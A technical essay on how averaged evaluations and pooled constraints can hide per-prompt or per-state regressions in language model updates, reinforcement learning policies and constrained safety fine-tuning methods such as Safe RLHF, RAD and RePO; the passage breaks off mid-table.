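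Anyone who treats 0.80 and 0.68 as the two policies' chances of success on the same incoming request can be made to lose money with certainty. Suppose they hold a ticket that pays out if the new policy succeeds on that request. They would pay a small fee to swap it for a ticket on the reference, then pay again to swap back once they learn whether the request is easy or hard. They end up with the original ticket and have lost two fees. Gong and Meng prove that Simpson's paradox is formally equivalent to this kind of *sure loss*.

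### Averages that hid losses in 2025 and 2026

Updates to commercial language models provide clear examples of masking. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 benchmark items covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and instruction following, with each model answering every item 50 times. An item counted as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Each response either passed or failed, so a higher pass rate is equivalent to dominance. Both models in each comparison answered the same items, which rules out a reversal.

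The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, each between two models on one benchmark, but in each of those six, between 4.4 and 8.3 percent of items became reliably worse. On the instruction-following benchmark, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average by 1.9 points, while about 34 of the 300 prompts became reliably better and about 25 reliably worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. They chose benchmarks on which models got many items right only some of the time, so the shares would probably be smaller on easier tests. They also quote OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who publicly admitted that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, his team had looked at average and median resource usage and missed cases in which usage was far higher.

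*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied smaller open-weight models for *negative flips*, items that the old model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of these. The old model's uncertainty only partly explained the flips, so a developer can't find them all just by checking where the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu took a single deterministic answer per item from each model, so their results show that the preferred answer changed but not how much the chance of a correct answer fell.

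Newer speech recognition systems can be worse than older ones for some groups of people. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on recordings of many English accents. The systems stayed reliable on mainstream US English, but for some minority accents the word error rate, which is the number of transcription errors as a share of the words spoken, rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation to the next. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank significantly over time in only two of eight datasets. The systems come from different developers, so they are not all successive versions of one product, but a customer who replaced an older system with a newer one could have seen the same losses.

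Such a loss barely shows up in standard tests. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accent diversity at all. One widely used multilingual corpus has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 transcribed hours, so even a 65-point deterioration on all 29 would add only about one point to the corpus average. *MixDPO* (2026) reports a similar effect of group size in a small language model trained on human preferences. The model fitted the preferences of under-represented education groups less well than the average suggested. Weighting each group equally in the average corrected this only partly.

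An average over single tries can also hide whether a model fails occasionally on every problem or always on the same few. A model that scores 97 percent on single tries will solve a problem four times in a row 89 percent of the time on average if its failures are spread evenly across problems, and 97 percent of the time if it always fails the same ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, so most failures affect people who send images. Kelly and colleagues compare models with a standard of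 perfect consistency, not with a reference policy, so these are not strictly cases of masking. They also kept only question families whose starting prompt at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly, so the figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

Rankings can change with the measure as well. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was 17.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single tries, with 58.3 percent, and second on succeeding 20 times out of 20, with 46.9 percent. Astra's successes are concentrated on tasks it almost always completes, while Kimi-K3's are spread over many tasks it completes only some of the time. Kimi-K3 may therefore be better for a user who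 can check the result and try again, and Astra for a company that runs the same task unattended every day.

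## Dominance from the start of a task and from every state

A policy's actions don't affect the prompt it starts with, but in a task with many steps they partly determine the situations it faces later. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file has to do the next step without it. A developer who wants dominance in every context therefore has to decide whether to compare the policy with its reference over whole tasks or from each point within a task onward.

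### States, returns and time shares

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the reward and the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. Language generation fits the model. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text.

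The *return from a state* s is the discounted total reward from starting in s and following the policy. The return from the start is the average of these returns over the starting states. A later state is weighted by its *time share*, the long-run proportion of steps the process spends there. For tasks that end, Russo instead uses the expected number of visits per task. Two policies that begin in the same states can have very different time shares.

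Dominance can apply to three different quantities:

- The return from the start of the task.
- The return from every state.
- The immediate reward in every state.

A policy that dominates its reference from every state also dominates it from the start of the task, because both policies face the same mix of starting states. Dominance in immediate reward in every state implies neither. For example, a robot can pack a fragile order carefully, for a reward of 0 now and 2 on delivery, or hastily, for 1 now and 0 on delivery. The hasty policy earns more at the packing step and the same as the careful policy in each delivery state, where no decisions remain. It therefore dominates in immediate reward in every state, but its undiscounted return from the start is 1, compared with 2 for the careful policy.

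### Fewer visits to a bad state, and worse results there

Suppose an agent's task ends in success (a return of 1) or failure (0), and the agent sometimes reaches a bad state along the way, such as a corrupted database.

| | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the bad state | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chance of failure from the bad state | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Chance of failure otherwise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
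| Total chance of failure | 0.110 | 0.108 |

Dominance here only compares failure rates, so the new policy dominates from the start and the reference dominates from the bad state.

In the earlier example of masking, better answers for the majority outweighed worse ones for the minority. Here the new policy does no better than the reference from either later state, and is ahead only because it reaches the bad state less often. If it reached the bad state as often as the reference, it would fail 14 percent of the time. Its worse handling of the bad state adds 3.0 percentage points to the chance of failure, and its rarer visits subtract 3.2. If it also failed slightly more often from the other state, 10.1 percent of the time, it would still be ahead in total, which would be a Simpson reversal from a changed mix. But an evaluator should not simply remove this change of mix, because avoiding the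 bad state is part of what the new policy does well.

The new policy is the better choice for a fresh task, but the reference is better if the database is already corrupted. If the new policy's chance of reaching the bad state rose above 2.5 percent, for instance because users began handing over half-finished work, it would no longer dominate from the start. A policy that follows the new one until it reaches the bad state, then switches to the reference, would fail only 10.2 percent of the time.

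### Checking one step at a time

A new policy dominates the reference from every state if, in each state, the return from using the new policy for one step and the reference afterwards dominates the return from using the reference throughout. This check avoids running the new policy to the end from every state.

The proof uses the *distributional Bellman operator*. Let η be a list that gives a return distribution for each state. The new policy's operator D turns η into a new list, whose entry for state s is the distribution of r + γG. Here r is the reward from taking one step with the new policy from s, and G is a return drawn from η(s′), where s′ is the next state. If η_ref is the reference's list, Dη_ref gives the return distributions from following the new policy for one step and the reference afterwards. The new policy's own list, η_new, satisfies Dη_new = η_new.

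Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) prove in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this operator preserves dominance. If one list dominates another in every state, it still does after D acts on both. For a given reward r and next state s′, a larger G gives a larger r + γG, so dominance at s′ carries over to r + γG. Averaging over r and s′ preserves this dominance because the new policy takes the step in both cases, so the probabilities are the same on both sides.

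The rest follows by repetition. Write η ≤ η′ when η′ dominates η in every state.

1. The check establishes that η_ref ≤ Dη_ref.
2. Applying D to both sides gives Dη_ref ≤ D²η_ref, and so on, so η_ref ≤ Dη_ref ≤ D²η_ref ≤ … ≤ Dⁿη_ref. The last list describes n steps of the new policy followed by the reference.
3. As n grows, Dⁿη_ref approaches η_new, because discounting shrinks the effect of everything after step n. Dominance survives this limit, so η_ref ≤ η_new.

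If every task ends within N steps, N repetitions are enough and the argument needs no discounting. In *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets*, Stachurski and Sargent (2023) prove for order-preserving operators in general that if applying the operator once gives an improvement, the limit of repeated applications is also an improvement. The argument also covers second-order dominance, because a concave utility function of r + γG is also concave in G. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* uses second-order dominance to compare the return distributions of the actions in each state and choose between them.

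*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves the order-preserving property for criteria whose rankings of distributions do not change under mixing and discounting. CVaR does not meet this condition, because mixing can change its rankings. For example, at α = 0.5, a certain 0 and an even gamble between 0 and 10 both have a CVaR of 0. After each is mixed half and half with a certain 5, their CVaRs are 0 and 2.5, respectively.

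The check is sufficient but not necessary. A new policy may start a difficult route that it can finish and still fail the check, because the reference takes over after one step and cannot finish the route.

One common training method, *success conditioning*, passes the check by construction. A developer runs the reference many times, keeps the successful runs, and trains a new policy to imitate the actions in them. Russo proves that if the imitation is exact, the new policy's chance of success is at least as high as the reference's from every state. For tasks that only succeed or fail, this is dominance from every state. The gain can be very small. If two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and the reference picks each equally often, the success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible improvement. A model trained on a finite sample only approximates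 the exact method, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

### Why a pooled one-step check is not enough

Averaging the one-step comparison over the states that the reference visits can mislead, though it is convenient because logs of the reference contain exactly those states. Suppose a delivery agent can take a main road or a shortcut.

| | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking the shortcut | 0.10 | 0.90 |
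| Chance of failure on the shortcut | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chance of failure on the main road | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total chance of failure | 0.095 | 0.280 |

The reference drives the shortcut well but takes it only a tenth of the time. If the new policy chose the route and the reference did the driving, the chance of failure would fall from 0.095 to 0.055, a gain of 0.040. The new policy's own driving adds 0.25 to the chance of failure on the shortcut, but the pooled check weights this by how often the reference takes the shortcut, so it counts as a loss of only 0.025. The check therefore shows a net gain of 0.015, even though the new policy fails almost three times as often as the reference because it takes the shortcut much more often and drives it worse.

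Russo gives the formula that explains the error. The change in the success rate is the sum of the one-step gains weighted by the reference's visits, plus a remainder:

Σ [d_new(s) − d_ref(s)] A(s),

where d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and A(s) is the one-step gain there. In this example the remainder is 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.200, so the total change is 0.015 − 0.200 = −0.185.

The pooled check can also be too pessimistic. In the bad-state example, the gain at the start is 0.008 and the weighted loss in the bad state is 0.030, so the check rejects a policy that dominates from the start. The per-state check is safe because, if no state has a one-step loss, changing the weights cannot make the sum negative. Trust-region methods, such as PPO, maximise the pooled sum but limit how far the policy can move, which keeps the approximation accurate.

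### A dominance constraint on long-run time shares

Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, build dominance into the optimisation itself. They maximise the long-run average reward subject to second-order dominance over a fixed benchmark Y. Let μ(s,a) be the share of steps on which the process is in state s and the policy takes action a, and let z(s,a) be the reward that the constraint covers, which can differ from the reward being maximised. The constraint is

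Σ μ(s,a) min(z(s,a) − η, 0) ≥ E[min(Y − η, 0)]

for every level η in the range of Y. In words, the average shortfall below any level must be no worse than the benchmark's.

The constraint and the average reward are linear in μ, so the best time shares solve a linear programme. The programme also requires that the shares add up to 1 and that the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. When Y has finitely many possible values, one dominance inequality per value is enough. The resulting policy chooses actions in each state in proportion to their shares in μ.

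The requirement is pooled because the sum runs over all states. A developer can use the reference's long-run rewards as Y, but then each policy's rewards are weighted by the share of time that policy spends in each state. If the percentages in the bad-state example were shares of time, and each failure were a step with a reward of 0, the new policy would meet the constraint despite its results in the bad state.

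The constraint also applies to the rewards of single steps, not to the return of a whole task. A policy that earns 0 on every step of half its tasks and 1 on every step of the rest has the same distribution of step rewards as one that alternates between 0 and 1 in every task, but the first policy's return is zero on half its tasks. Haskell and Jain's discounted version gives later steps less weight but still adds up shortfalls step by step.

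### Keeping to the requirement midway

A plan is *dynamically consistent* if it stays optimal at every later stage, as *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) explains. Constraints that apply only at the start of a task often break this property. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example that Haviv published in 1996. The process may spend at most an expected 12.5 percent of its time in undesirable states. With probability one half, it enters a region where the share is 20 percent whatever the policy does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the policy can earn 10 per step, or 20 per step with 10 percent of the time in undesirable states. The higher-reward option would bring the overall expected share to 15 percent, so the constraint rules it out at the start. Once the process is in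 y, however, the other region is no longer possible and 10 percent is within the limit, so the higher-reward option becomes optimal.

The same kind of constraint can also become too loose. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, a person limits their overall chance of going broke. If their chance of winning the lottery is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because going broke after such a rare win barely raises the overall chance.

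Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that chooses between two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected damage. Its sensor is equally likely to indicate that tunnel A is rocky, which puts the expected damage there at 8, or clear, which puts it at 2. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so the optimal plan enters tunnel A even after a rocky reading. The paper calls this *stochastic self-destruction*. If the rover plans again after a rocky reading, it takes tunnel B, but it then does worse on average than if it had chosen B at the outset.

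Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should keep to its original plan in such cases. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) explains the dynamic consistency axiom as telling decision makers to ignore consequences in states that they know will not occur. By contrast, in McClennen's *resolute choice*, the agent honours the plan as a kind of cooperation between its present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) objects that people may be psychologically unable to do this. The objection is weaker for a trained policy that executes a fixed rule, but stronger for an agent that plans again at each step. There is still a reason to keep to the plan, because if the agent always takes the higher-reward option in y, whoever set the limit for whole tasks gets 15 percent instead of 12.5.

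Dominance over a reference removes part of this conflict. If the agent reaches the bad state and switches to the reference's better procedure, total failure falls to 0.102, and the policy still dominates from the start. By the averaging argument, any midway change that dominates the planned continuation preserves dominance from the start. The conflict returns when the agent also has another goal, such as saving money. Suppose that a careless repair of the database is cheaper. Dominance from the start then allows the agent to fail in the bad state 60 percent of the time if it has a 2 percent chance of reaching that state, and every time if the chance is 1 percent.

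One remedy is to replace the constraint with an extra term in the reward. Haskell and Jain prove, under technical conditions, that the constraint acts like a fixed concave utility function u of the constrained quantity z, added to the reward r. In almost every state that it visits in the long run, the optimal policy chooses the action that maximises r + u(z) plus the expected value of continuing from the next state. An agent that maximises this modified reward has no reason to change its policy later, although it may be indifferent between several policies, only some of which meet the constraint.

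Another remedy is to let the agent track its running total. Whether a task will end above a given total depends on the reward so far, which the state may not record. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, add this running total to the state and train one policy that accepts different cost budgets. In a simulated driving task, a version that limited only the average cost sometimes exceeded twice its budget. Penalising only the cost above the budget cut the expected excess to almost zero, with a small loss of return. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) also has the policy track its remaining budget, but it limits the probability of exceeding the budget, which constrains the CDF at only one threshold. In both methods, the requirement still applies to the task as a whole.

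A constraint can instead apply at every later point. Ho and colleagues require that the cost so far plus the expected cost to come stays within the limit after every possible history, which rules out entering tunnel A after a warning. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) uses a comparable "risk-to-go" to resolve Haviv's example. Absolute limits can be impossible to meet, however. No policy in Haviv's example could keep every path below 12.5 percent, because half the paths enter the 20 percent region. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what decisions can affect. Comparing a policy with a reference does this automatically, since both have the same returns where there is nothing to choose.

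Even when a policy must dominate its reference from every state, the agent may later have reason to abandon its plan. An early risk may be acceptable only because the plan is cautious afterwards, but once the agent gets there, a bolder choice may also pass the test. The one-step check prevents this by allowing or forbidding each choice based only on the current state and the reference's returns. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with fewer options, in which the plan with the highest expected return from the start remains the best one later. However, the check also forbids routes that only the new policy could finish.

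## Overall and per-prompt constraints in language model training

When a language model answers a prompt once, the prompt is the whole context because there are no later states. Whether a requirement applies overall or to each prompt then depends on whether the training objective averages over prompts before or after comparing with the limit. The most widely used objective averages first, so its requirement applies only overall.

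### One limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness, which ordinary RLHF mixes. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness data. C scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

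Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a requirement on every response: maximise the expected reward subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible responses, they replace this with a limit on the average,

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where the expectation runs over prompts and responses together and the developer chooses d. Training subtracts the average cost, multiplied by a number λ, from the average reward. λ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. After three rounds of this training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 percent.

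The same λ applies to every prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show what follows from this by solving the problem exactly. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β),

where r is the reward and c the cost. Suppose that a harmful answer costs 1 and a safe one 0, that β is 1, and that the reference answers harmfully half of the time on every prompt. On 90 percent of prompts the two answers are equally helpful. On the other 10 percent the harmful answer earns 4 more points of reward. If the limit on the average cost is 0.195, the λ that just meets it is 2.

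| Chance of a harmful answer | Reference | One λ (2) | Separate λ (1.65 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts (90 percent) | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Prompts where harm is more helpful (10 percent) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Overall | 0.500 | 0.195 | 0.195 |

With one λ, the harmful share falls overall but rises from 50 to 88 percent on the second kind of prompt. Because an answer is either harmful or not, the new policy dominates the reference in cost overall, but the reference dominates on those prompts. This masking is the exact optimum of the objective, not a failure of training. The average limit reduces harm wherever doing so reduces helpfulness least. A larger λ for the second kind of prompt would keep its harmful share at the reference's level and still meet the overall limit, with slightly more harm on ordinary prompts.

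The average limit is still common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the standard constrained RLHF objective. The exact solution above can also be applied without changing the model's weights. A developer estimates λ on a small set of prompts, samples several responses to each new prompt, and keeps the one with the highest r − λc.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed a different weakness, that the average cost measured in training is only an estimate. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a pessimistic estimate of the cost and then tests the resulting model on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the mean cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. In single training runs of Llama3.2-3B,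 a small open-weight model, with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

The added confidence still applies only to a pooled mean. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 held-out prompts get a response with a cost of −10, and the other 100 get one with a cost of 5. The mean is −8.5, the standard deviation is 4.5, and the 90 percent upper bound is about −8.3. The model would pass with a limit of 0, or even −8, although it answers the other 100 prompts harmfully. The HC-RLHF experiments include one check by group, in which GPT-4 compared the method's responses with Safe RLHF's in eight categories of harm. HC-RLHF did at least as well in each. The published percentages correspond to 83 prompts, or about ten per category, so only a large loss in one category would have been visible.

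### Dominance over pooled costs

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on mean cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Their method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), uses the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference. Each training round works roughly as follows.

1. The policy answers each prompt in a batch twice, and the cost model scores every answer.
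2. The software gathers the scores from all processors into one list, sorts it, and reads off a fixed set of quantiles, to set against the reference's quantiles. The comparison no longer uses which prompt a score came from.
3. An *optimal transport* calculation finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a score upwards costs the distance moved, and moving it downwards is free. The cheapest plan matches scores of equal rank, so the total cost is G = ∫ max(Q_ref(p) − Q_new(p), 0) dp, the sum of the gaps at the ranks where the new policy is less harmful than the reference.
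4. A small smoothing term makes G easy to differentiate. Each response then earns a bonus that depends on where its cost falls among the pooled quantiles. Two responses with the same cost get the same bonus, even if one answers a prompt that the reference already handled well and the other a prompt that it handled badly.
5. A multiplier like the λ of Safe RLHF increases the bonus while G is below a target κ.

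The constraint is therefore G ≥ κ, which is not the same as dominance. Let L = ∫ max(Q_new(p) − Q_ref(p), 0) dp be the sum of the gaps at the ranks where the new policy is more harmful. Dominance requires L to be zero, whatever the size of G. Suppose the reference's cost is always 0, and the new policy's cost is −25 half of the time and 15 the other half. Then G is 12.5, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 10, but L is 7.5, and half of the new policy's responses are more harmful than anything the reference produces. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on these reverse violations vanishing, and say that they typically approach zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. Without the smoothing, the bonus gives zero weight to the ranks where the new policy is more harmful.

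The mean cost falls by G − L, so any policy that lowers the mean by at least κ also has G of at least κ. The unweighted RAD constraint is therefore weaker than the corresponding limit on the mean. The policy in the example lowers the mean cost by only 5, so it would violate a Safe RLHF limit of −10. RAD can still train a different model because the bonus steers learning differently, but any advantage over the average limit has to come from the bonus, since the constraint itself is no stricter.

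Chittepu and colleagues also weight the ranks, for example by counting only the worst tenth of costs. This focuses training on the worst costs in the pooled list, whichever prompts they come from.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, using BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. They set κ to 10 and Safe RLHF's limit to −10, because the reference's mean cost was about 0. They then compared the methods on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The figures are averages over three training runs.

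| Model | Safe responses on BeaverTails (%) | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: won / tied / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55 | |
| Safe RLHF | 93 | |
| RAD, all ranks equal | 92 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, linear weights | 94 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
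| RAD, power weights | 96 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

The last four versions use different formulas to give more weight to higher costs. The version that treats all ranks equally, which is the closest to plain dominance, did no better than Safe RLHF on either test. Most of the versions that emphasise the tail did better, most clearly on HarmBench with the power and exponential weights. The HarmBench results are the more independent evidence, because the BeaverTails shares come from the same cost model that trained the policies. They suggest that emphasising the tail helps, but don't show that dominance itself does.

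HarmBench also compared each model with the reference. The equal-weight version lost on 25.1 percent of prompts, and Safe RLHF lost on 11.5 percent. Some of these losses may be due to chance, but the training objective does not rule out real ones. The published scores are totals over all prompts.

### Sorting matches one prompt with another

Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) replace a requirement on every prompt with a pooled one in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The *margin* for each pair is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. Melnyk and colleagues interpret DPO as requiring the new policy's margin to be at least as large as the reference's for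 every pair. They instead require the distribution of the new policy's margins to dominate the distribution of the reference's.

With n pairs, they sort both lists of margins and compute

(1/n) Σ h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎),

where u₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest margin under the new policy, v₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest under the reference, and h is a penalty on gaps that are negative or too small. Nothing ties the i-th lowest margin in one list to the same prompt as the i-th lowest in the other. Four prompts are enough to show the effect.

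| Prompt | Reference margin | New margin | Change on this prompt | Reference margin of equal rank | Gap by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 | +3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The new policy's margin is 0.5 higher than the reference's at every rank, so it dominates overall. On prompts 3 and 4, however, it favours the preferred response less strongly than the reference does. One penalty that Melnyk and colleagues consider is the squared shortfall below a target gap. With a target of 0.5, the sorted loss is zero, so training would stop here. Applied prompt by prompt, the same penalty would be 0, 0, 1 and 9, an average of 2.5, nearly all of it from prompt 4. The sorted version compares the new policy's margin of 1.5 on prompt 4 with the reference's margin of 1 on prompt 1, so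 it finds no shortfall there.

Melnyk and colleagues have a good reason to pool. Some datasets contain preferred responses to one set of prompts and rejected responses to another, so no prompt has a pair to compare. But pooling assumes that a margin of 1 means the same on every prompt. A typical margin may be 4 on prompts where the rejected response is obviously bad and 1 on prompts where the two responses are nearly equally good. RAD also matches pooled costs by rank, so it relies on the cost model to put harm from very different prompts on one scale.

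### Applying the limit before averaging

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the weakness of a limit on average cost "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average, −2.5, meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

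Their remedy, RePO, penalises the average of max(C, 0) instead of the average of C. Safe responses then count as 0 rather than as a negative number, so they cannot offset harmful ones. In the example, the penalised average is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, requiring its average to be zero is the same as requiring every response to be safe (ignoring cases of probability zero). Dai and colleagues had given up that requirement as too hard to enforce.

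In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also use a penalty of the form max(·, 0), but they apply it to the average cost. In the example, averaging first gives a penalty of max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the harmful response goes unpunished. They chose this deliberately, arguing that enforcement on each sample would need a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and would make training "brittle". This is a fair objection to a penalty on the single worst response. RePO avoids this problem by averaging the violations, although a finite penalty can then leave some of them in place.

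RePO sorts each batch into safe and harmful responses. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the harmful ones for a weighted mix of helpfulness and lower cost. The weight on cost rises with every violation up to a cap and never falls. In Safe RLHF, the weight falls once the average cost is below the limit, even if many responses are still harmful. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting from a model whose average cost already met the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit made it no safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

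They also compared finished models. In the following table, the mean costs and the first column of safe shares come from the cost model, and the second column of safe shares comes from GPT-4. The last column gives the change in average reward from the starting model.

| | Mean cost | Safe, cost model (%) | Safe, GPT-4 (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 | |
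| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 | +0.16 |
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 | +1.01 |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached a mean cost far below the limit of 0 while 23 percent of its responses were still unsafe, which is safety compensation in a trained model. RePO did better there, but its mean cost was also much lower, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from that. The Alpaca-7B comparison is cleaner because the mean costs are similar. There, 3.9 percent of RePO's responses were unsafe, compared with 9.4 percent for Safe RLHF. However, Peng and colleagues used the publicly released Safe RLHF model, so the two models may differ in more than the penalty.

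RePO does not test per-prompt dominance, because it compares each response with a fixed limit, not with the reference's performance. It uses the reference only in the usual penalty for moving away from it. A policy can meet either requirement without meeting the other. If the reference's cost on some prompt is always −15 and the new policy's is always −1, the new policy meets RePO's limit but the reference dominates it. If the reference answers another prompt harmfully 40 percent of the time and the new policy does so 20 percent of the time, with the same costs for each kind of answer, the new policy dominates but breaks the limit. If all that matters is whether a response is safe, a policy that met RePO's limit on every response would dominate any reference on every prompt, but none of the trained models met the limit on every response.

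### A separate limit for each example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison of the two scopes in *Every Sample Counts*. They trained small models under an average limit and under a limit on every training example, and measured how badly each model broke the limit on new examples. Training adjusts a single λ under the average limit, but a separate λ for each example under the per-example limit. Each example's λ grows as long as that example breaks the limit. This applies the separate λ of the earlier table to single examples.

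In their safety task, a Llama-7B model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference on ordinary instructions. It also had to give a refusal at least a fixed probability on every unsafe prompt and at most another fixed probability on every safe one. The other two tasks were deciding when to call a software tool and ranking retrieved passages. For each task, they averaged the constraint values over the worst 5 percent of test examples, where higher values are worse.

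| Worst 5 percent of examples | Average limit | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Tool calling | 18 | 9.4 |
| Passage ranking | 120 | 2.4 |

In the ranking task, the model with the average limit met it by a wide margin on easy examples and failed badly on hard ones. Tightening the average limit did not reduce these failures, so it could not replace a limit on each example. In the safety task, the model with per-example limits refused every unsafe prompt in the test and lost 5 percent on a standard measure of helpfulness. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered that score by 9 percent.

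The per-example limits also gave a better average on the main objective in the safety and ranking tasks, and about the same in tool calling. With exact optimisation and the same limit for both methods, per-example limits could not give a better average, because every policy that meets them also meets the average limit. The gain must come from how training searches for a solution, from the limits that Hounie and colleagues chose, or from better behaviour on new examples. It may not carry over to larger models or other training methods.

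Some examples may be mislabelled or have limits that are impossible to satisfy, and enforcing a limit on each one then distorts the whole model. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tried a version that can loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. In the safety task, one such version kept the model closer to its reference than the strict version did, but the share of harmless responses on a set of test prompts fell from 96 to 77 percent.

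These limits are fixed numbers, as in RePO. If refusal were the only outcome that counted, setting each prompt's limit at the reference's refusal rate would turn the safety task into a test of per-prompt dominance. When the published methods are grouped by scope and standard of comparison, one combination has almost no examples.

| | Pooled over prompts | Separately for each prompt or response |
|---|---|---|
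| Fixed limit | Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF, Certifiable Safe RLHF | RePO, *Every Sample Counts* |
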